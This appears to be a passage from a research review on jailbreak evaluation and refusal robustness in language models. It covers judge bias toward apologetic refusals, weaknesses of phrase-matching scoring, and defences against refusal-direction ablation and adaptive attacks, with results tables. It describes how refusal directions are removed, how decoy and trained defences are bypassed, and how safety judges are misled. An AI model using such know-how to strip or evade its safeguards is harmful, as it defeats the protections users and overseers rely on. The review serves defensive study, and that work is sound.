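Researchers often use general-purpose language models to judge safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 such judges by pairing each answer with a copy that had an apologetic refusal added at the start. The two are equally safe, so a judge should declare a tie. Nine judges preferred the copy, by net margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One preferred the original, and one almost always declared a tie.

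The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's answers then raised its win rate by at most 15 points. Panels of several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

A judge that agrees with human labels can still be misled by stock phrases. If most of the safe answers in a labelled test set begin with an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the hardest to mislead.

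Models can start to refuse and then comply, even without an attack. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* compared nine models and found 555 unsafe answers, of which 250 (45%) first leaned toward refusing. Jailbreaks can also produce this pattern. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) compared successful jailbreaks with the same models' refusals of the plain requests. The jailbroken answer and the refusal began with the same word in 10.0% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.5% for Gemma 2 2B, mostly with a few kinds of jailbreak. Not all of these jailbroken answers began with a refusal. In one, the shared word was "I", a pronoun in the refusal and a Roman numeral in the jailbroken answer.

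### Scoring attacks by searching for refusal phrases

A simpler way to score an attack is to check the answer against a list of known refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if none appears. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) writes that this method needs few resources and is reproducible, but is only a weak indicator of whether a model complied.

Phrase matching wrongly counts a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack, and an answer that refuses and then complies as a failed one. Zhou and colleagues note that a harmful answer that ends with a legal warning can also count as a refusal, while an answer that agrees and then changes the subject, or merely repeats the request, can count as a success. Changing how much of the answer the software searches does not solve the problem, because searching only the beginning misses late refusals, and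 searching further picks up warnings that follow harmful content.

Zhou and colleagues tested several scoring methods on answers from a set of 300 that they had labelled by hand. Phrase matching had an accuracy of 0.74. GPT-4, the HarmBench classifier and a small model that looks for contradictions in the text each scored 0.80, and a majority vote of those three scored 0.82. The vote beat each of them by at most six answers, so the evidence for combining judges is weaker than the evidence against phrase matching.

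Phrase matching can be much less accurate than a language model at judging whether an attack succeeded. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 62 of 100 answers, and GPT-4 on 92. The error rates imply that phrase matching counted about 33 failed attacks as successes and missed about 5 real successes. GPT-4 also missed about 5, but it counted only about 3 failed attacks as successes.

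Phrase matching can change which of two models looks safer. When Zhou and colleagues ran the original gradient-based attack, phrase matching gave success rates of 24% for Llama 2 13B and 56% for Llama 3.1 8B. The HarmBench classifier gave 53% and 40%, reversing the order. Phrase matching could also overstate the success of their own attack, which makes listed refusals less likely, if the attack and the scoring use similar lists. However, their attack did better than the original on every model in this comparison when the classifier scored the answers.

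Using a model as the judge does not guarantee a good measurement. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, an early version of Llama Guard scored 0.60, below phrase matching. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a later version, Llama Guard 3 8B, agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five of its errors were safe answers it counted as harmful. The two tests used different answers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the newer version.

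Mu compared six current judges on the same human-labelled answers. The best one, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer covers each, agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 answers. On 330 answers with no explicit refusal, a judge that gives a single overall verdict was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the answers it called successful jailbreaks were not. Its accuracy was still high because 257 of the 330 attacks had failed, so even a judge that called every attack a failure would have been 78% accurate.

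### Why this matters for comparing uniform and varied refusals

A study that counts refusals by matching a list of phrases will overestimate how often attacks succeed against a model trained to vary its refusals. Suppose two models each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests and comply with the other 10, but one uses a stock refusal and the other varies its wording. If the list catches 95% of the stock refusals and 60% of the varied ones, and no harmful answer contains a listed phrase, the measured attack success rates will be 14.5% and 46%. The second model will appear about three times as easy to attack, although the true rate is 10% for both.

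A single list of refusal phrases works better for some existing models than for others. Chae and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 usually declined directly, Qwen2.5 often apologised, and Mistral tended to begin with a caveat. The 15 handwritten statements in *Refuse without Refusal* are even harder to match, because some neither apologise nor say that the model is unable to help. A filter that checks only the opening of a response would also miss the extended refusals of Abu Shairah and colleagues, which begin with a neutral overview.

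A judge that relies on refusal cues could bias the comparison the same way, making a model with stock refusals look safer than it is. If the model starts with its usual refusal and then complies, the judge may call the answer safe. Varied refusals can also mislead the judge this way, but Feng and colleagues found large differences between wordings, so the size of the error could depend on which refusals a model learned.

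The main studies of refusal wording did not rely on phrase lists alone. Abu Shairah and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B as their main judge, and *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* used GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues reported results from phrase matching, the HarmBench classifier and their ensemble.

Labunets used WildGuard, the guard that a refusal at the start of an answer misled most often. For 51.5% of the harmful answers in the tests by Feng and colleagues, at least one of the three inserted sentences changed WildGuard's label to a refusal. If Labunets's models sometimes began with a refusal after ablation and then answered the question, WildGuard may have counted those answers as surviving refusals. The error could also differ between the copies trained on few openings and those trained on many, although there is no way to tell which would benefit. Having people label a sample of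 the answers would settle this.

### The benefits of recognisable refusals

Predictable refusals make some kinds of oversight easier. A user who sees a familiar phrase knows at once that the model has declined, and can rephrase a harmless request or look elsewhere. An auditor can count refusals across thousands of answers and compare versions of a model. Monitoring software can raise an alert when the refusal rate suddenly changes, without sending every answer to another model.

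Researchers do not appear to have measured these benefits directly, but existing tools make them plausible. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scores about 215,000 answers mainly with a list of 30 phrases, because this method is free, immediate and always gives the same result. The paper reports that the list works well on standard refusals but may miss unusual ones, and it checks its conclusions using a language model as a second judge.

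Guard models are also good at recognising refusals. The five that Feng and colleagues tested on this identified 98.0 to 99.6% of them. But they labelled 10 to 19% of other answers as refusals, so an auditor who relied on them could overestimate how often a model refuses.

An automated attack can also use a recognisable refusal as a signal that an attempt has failed and that it should try again, as in the attack that Chae and colleagues studied.

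Refusals can vary and still be easy to recognise if the model says clearly that it is declining. Varying the words and giving a specific reason should avoid some of the false refusals that come with a fixed opening. A developer could also have the system record each refusal in a separate field, so monitoring software would not have to infer it from the text. The software would still need to check the whole answer, because a model can record a refusal and then comply.

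## Whether the gains survive an attacker who adapts

Most of the attacks described so far are older than the defences they faced. A real attacker can study a defence first and redesign the attack to get around it, which is called an adaptive attack. A defence designed to stop one particular attack may do nothing against a slightly different one.

### Results that depend on the attack

A developer can rotate the refusal direction inside a model so that the same signal points somewhere else, but an attacker who measures the direction again on the altered model can remove it about as easily as before. The defence looks perfect if it is tested only against an attacker who removes the old direction. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tried a rotation of this kind on Llama 3 8B, and removing the newly measured direction still succeeded on 68% of requests.

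*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, and bypassed them with stronger, adaptive attacks. Sometimes an attacker only needs to switch to another known attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined two defences meant to stop people from training a model's safety away. Direction ablation, which neither defence was designed to stop, succeeded 80% of the time against one and 76% against the other, compared with 93% on the undefended model.

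Even tests of nominally the same attack can give very different results. Three groups ran direction ablation on Llama 3 8B models defended by latent adversarial training, which trains a model to refuse even while its activations are being altered. The attack's success rate was about 7% for Muhamed and colleagues, 52% for Coalson and Hong and 91% in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. The groups differed in how they chose the direction and where they removed it, and the defended models may have differed too. A low success rate in a single test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

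Having the original model can also make an attack more effective. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ablation succeeded on 1.2% of requests against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers when the researchers measured the refusal direction on that model, and on 48.0% when they used the direction from the original Llama 3. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, proposes a defence that disguises the refusal signal, but warns that it is useful only if the developer applies it before first releasing the weights. Anyone who has the original model can attack that instead. Truong tested the defence against one standard form of ablation, so its resistance to a more persistent attacker is unknown.

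For tests against adaptive attackers, *Fool's Gold* (2026) adopts the sensible rule that researchers should derive the attack again against the defended model and state what the attacker knows and can do.

### Decoys and repeated re-estimation

The best evidence on adaptive ablation comes from Muhamed and colleagues, who designed a defence and then tried to break it. Their defence leaves the refusal mechanism in place and misleads the attacker about where it is. They edit a few little-used neurons so that harmful prompts cause a large extra shift in the activations, at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares average activations then measures approximately

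d = r + su,

where r is the true refusal direction, u is the decoy direction, with length one, and s is the size of the decoy shift. If s is ten times the length of r, the cosine similarity between d and r is 1/√101, or about 0.1. Removing d then takes away only about 1% of the refusal signal along r.

The researchers prove a more general bound for an attacker who removes several directions. The overlap between those directions and refusal is at most the ratio of the strength of the refusal signal in the attacker's measurements to the strength of the weakest direction removed. Strong decoys make that ratio small. But the bound covers only one fixed set of measurements, and an attacker can always take new ones.

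On Llama 3 8B, the defence cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85% to 1.8%. It required no retraining and about two minutes of computation on a single processor. The researchers then let the attacker measure again after each removal, for up to eight rounds, and stop at the most successful round. The worst-case success rate rose to 65%, compared with 58% against the best trained defence.

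The 1.8% and 65% figures come from different versions of the defence and different judges. The first two columns of this table use the same judge throughout, and the last row uses the version with eight groups of decoys. Answer quality is a score out of 10 on a conversation test. Before the attack, all these models scored between 7.4 and 7.9. The last column gives results for a public tool that automatically searches for changes to the weights, averaged over three judges.

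| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Success in first round | Success in worst round | Answer quality in worst round | Success of automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 7.5 | 88.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 75% | 7.1 | 24.0% |
| ReFAT | 3% | 60% | 3.5 | 85.3% |
| RepBend | 4% | 58% | 6.6 | 1.3% |
| Decoys | 0% | 65% | 6.2 | 22.7% |

ReFAT trains a model to refuse with its refusal direction missing, and RepBend reshapes its activations on harmful content. All four defences look excellent in the first round. In the worst round, the best of them is only 15 points below the undefended model, and circuit breakers do no better than no defence. If these test sets were similar in size to those for standard ablation, which had 100 to 159 prompts, the gap between 58% and 65% could easily be due to chance.

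The defences did make the attack do more damage to the model's answers. The undefended model kept nearly all of its answer quality after it was broken, while the decoy version lost about a fifth and ReFAT lost half. The order of the defences is quite different for the automated search, which was almost as successful against ReFAT as against no defence and hardly worked against RepBend.

If a defender spreads a fixed total decoy strength B evenly over k directions, each decoy has a strength of B/√k. Adding decoys therefore helps against an attacker who removes many directions but hurts against one who removes a single direction. When Muhamed and colleagues went from one decoy per layer to four, the success rate of single-direction ablation rose from 10% to 27%, while the success rate of an attack on sixteen directions fell from 5% to 2%.

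This defence also relies on predictable refusal openings. Part of its training objective requires the most likely of a few fixed refusal openings to score higher at the first token than the most likely of a few agreeing ones. Without that part, standard ablation succeeded on 41.8% of requests instead of 1.8%, and training could produce answers that begin by agreeing and turn to a refusal mid-sentence. So a defence can be built around stock openings and still do about as well as the trained alternatives. The researchers did not try a longer or more varied list, so the benefit may come from refusing early, regardless of the wording.

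Muhamed and colleagues cite Abu Shairah and colleagues' work on extended refusals but did not attack their models, and there seems to be no other adaptive test of extended refusals. We don't know whether extended refusals would survive repeated re-estimation, because Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction from each tuned model, and all four defences in the table did well after one removal. We also don't know whether the varied openings that Labunets studied would survive repeated re-estimation.

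### Teaching a model to refuse late

On the symptom view, these failures have little to do with wording, and a developer should repair the refusal mechanism itself. The oldest proposed repair addresses a model's inability to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. In 2024, Qi and colleagues and, separately, Youliang Yuan and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal.

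*Beyond Surface Alignment* tests a version of this training with the loss

L = −α log p(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) − (1 − α) log p(answer | request).

The first term trains the model to break off after k harmful tokens, where k is between 20 and 25. The second term covers ordinary examples, and α = 0.2 sets the balance between the two terms.

The paper's own method, DeepRefusal, adds a second repair, which removes the refusal direction from the activations at random points during training so that the model must learn to refuse without it. The table separates the effects of the two repairs on attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In the first attack, the attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer.

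| Training | Supplied harmful opening | Direction ablation | Gradient-based prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% | 62.0% |
| Late refusals | 3.0% | 77.7% | 50.0% |
| Refusals with the direction removed | 83.7% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Late refusals almost eliminated the first weakness and left the second nearly unchanged. Training with the direction removed did the reverse. This is good evidence that the two faults behind the symptom view are separate and that a developer has to fix both. Stopping the gradient-based attack also took both repairs. Every row after the first used refusals from the same training set, so their wording can't explain the differences.

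Training on ordinary refusals raised the gradient-based attack's success rate from 24% to 62%. The test used only 100 requests, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

Coalson and Hong had better results with late-refusal training. In their tests of Llama 3 8B, ablation succeeded on 2% or 16% of requests, depending on how they found the direction, far below the 77.7% in the table. But their Gemma 2 9B model remained vulnerable to an attack that disguises the request, which succeeded 82% of the time both before and after the training. The attack cut activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%, and the trained model still depended on that one signal to refuse late. When they restored the direction while the model was answering, the success rate fell to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%.

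*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* finds that attackers can still undo late-refusal training because compliant tokens stay highly ranked among a model's possible next tokens. It proposes training that corrects these tokens' ranks as well as their probabilities.

### Training without the refusal direction

ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) came before DeepRefusal and uses a similar idea, but it measures the refusal direction repeatedly during training, while DeepRefusal measures it once at the start. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.

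ReFAT's results have been hard to reproduce. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably match its published results. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that when its own method was changed to keep measuring the refusal direction during training, ablation succeeded on 75.8% of requests. It also reports that directions measured this way were unstable and often failed to control refusal. These findings, along with the 60% and 85% that Muhamed and colleagues report for stronger attackers, leave little reason to rely on ReFAT alone.

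DeepRefusal has more support, but its protection varies by model. In the original tests, ablation still succeeded on 36.9% of requests to Llama 2 7B, and an attack that disguises requests as code succeeded on 73.5% of requests to Mistral 7B. Coalson and Hong later attacked a DeepRefusal version of Llama 3 8B, for which the original paper had reported a 0.2% success rate for ablation. They succeeded on 16% of requests by ablating the usual refusal direction, the kind used in DeepRefusal's training, and on 37.5% by ablating one found by optimisation.

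The protection also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. With late refusals alone, Llama 3 refused 20% of harmless requests in a test of false refusals. This rose to 28.5% when DeepRefusal removed the direction with a probability of 0.5 at each chosen point, and to 49.5% when it always removed the direction. Lowering the probability to 0.3 kept false refusals down, but ablation still succeeded on 73.5% of requests.

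A related method in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* simulates the ablation attack during training, choosing the layer where the attack does the most damage. On an otherwise undefended model, this cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. Its designers present the method as a first attempt.

None of these studies compared uniform refusal wording with varied wording. ReFAT and DeepRefusal both train on refusals that another model wrote in advance, as Coalson and Hong point out. Those refusals may differ from one another.

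### Building independent mechanisms

The most ambitious fix is Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training. In each round, they find a direction that controls refusal, disable it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without them. After ten rounds, the model should have several mechanisms, any one of which is enough to make it refuse.

The benefit of having several mechanisms depends on their failing independently. An attack that disables each of five mechanisms 80% of the time will disable all five about 33% of the time if they fail independently, but 80% of the time if they always fail together. In that case, adding more mechanisms doesn't lower the attack's success rate.

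The researchers compared their models with four other defences. The table's first column averages six prompt attacks on five models. The second averages two versions of ablation, each of which removes a single direction, on four of those models. The third gives the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the five models answered.

| Training | Success of prompt attacks | Success of ablation | Harmless requests answered |
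|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92.4% |
| Late refusals | 11.1% | 12.1% | 58.8% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4.5% | 5.5% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 22.4% | 61.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 59.6% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 2.5% | 79.6% |

Fail-closed training had the lowest average success rate for prompt attacks, at 1.6%, but its lead over latent adversarial training was not statistically significant. Its advantages were clearer against ablation and on harmless requests. The last column may overstate its performance somewhat, because its training data included 200 prompts from the same collection as the test.

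In Coalson and Hong's tests, continuous adversarial training came second in resisting ablation. Xhonneux and colleagues had used this method to teach models one fixed refusal, and Coalson and Hong presumably kept that target when they used the official models or code. If so, the result conflicts with the weakness view, which predicts that such models should be easy to ablate. The models may have resisted ablation partly because they refused so much, since they answered fewer than half of the harmless requests.

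Fail-closed training did not vary the wording of refusals either. Each model learned from its own refusals, though Llama 2 learned some of its harmless answers from Llama 3. A keyword filter discarded any answer it did not recognise as a refusal, which would tend to keep the familiar phrases. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on ready-made answers instead, attacks succeeded almost twice as often. That comparison also changed the answers to harmless requests, so it is weak evidence about refusal wording by itself, but it does suggest that replacing a model's usual phrases makes attacks more likely to succeed.

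Measurements inside the models partly support the claim that the refusal mechanisms are independent. The mechanisms depend on each other less than in an ordinary model, but they are not fully separate. On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions found in training raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When training disabled only the latest direction in each round, the same test raised the share to 97%. But only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts, and jailbreaks weakened all five at once, by 10 to 58%.

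The attacks were only partly adaptive. Three of the six prompt attacks searched for new prompts against each defended model, and the other three used fixed templates or rewordings. Coalson and Hong did not redesign any of them for this defence. They also did not repeat the ablation with fresh measurements, the method that defeated the other defences in tests by Muhamed and colleagues. On Llama 3 8B, a single newly optimised direction already succeeded on 17% of requests.

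Some other attacks still succeeded. When the attacker supplied the opening of a harmful answer, fail-closed training cut the average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama 3 8B still complied at least 83.5% of the time. A model with redundant refusal mechanisms may still not refuse once an answer has begun, which is the other half of the problem according to the symptom view. The training worked fairly well against repeated attempts. When attackers tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, they succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama 2 7B, down from 98%, and on 12% of requests to Gemma 2 2B, down from 82%.

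On Granite 4.1 8B, an IBM model from 2026, prompt attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against DeepRefusal and 1.9% of the time against fail-closed training. But DeepRefusal answered only 38% of the harmless requests that look harmful, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

If developers had widely adopted defences like these, refusals should be harder to remove from newer open models than from older ones. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that refusals have not become uniformly harder to remove, and that the result depends on the models, the method and the attacker's budget.

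*Fool's Gold* assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusal, and changes what the model produces afterwards so that they get deceptive content. This kind of defence does not depend on how the model words its refusals.
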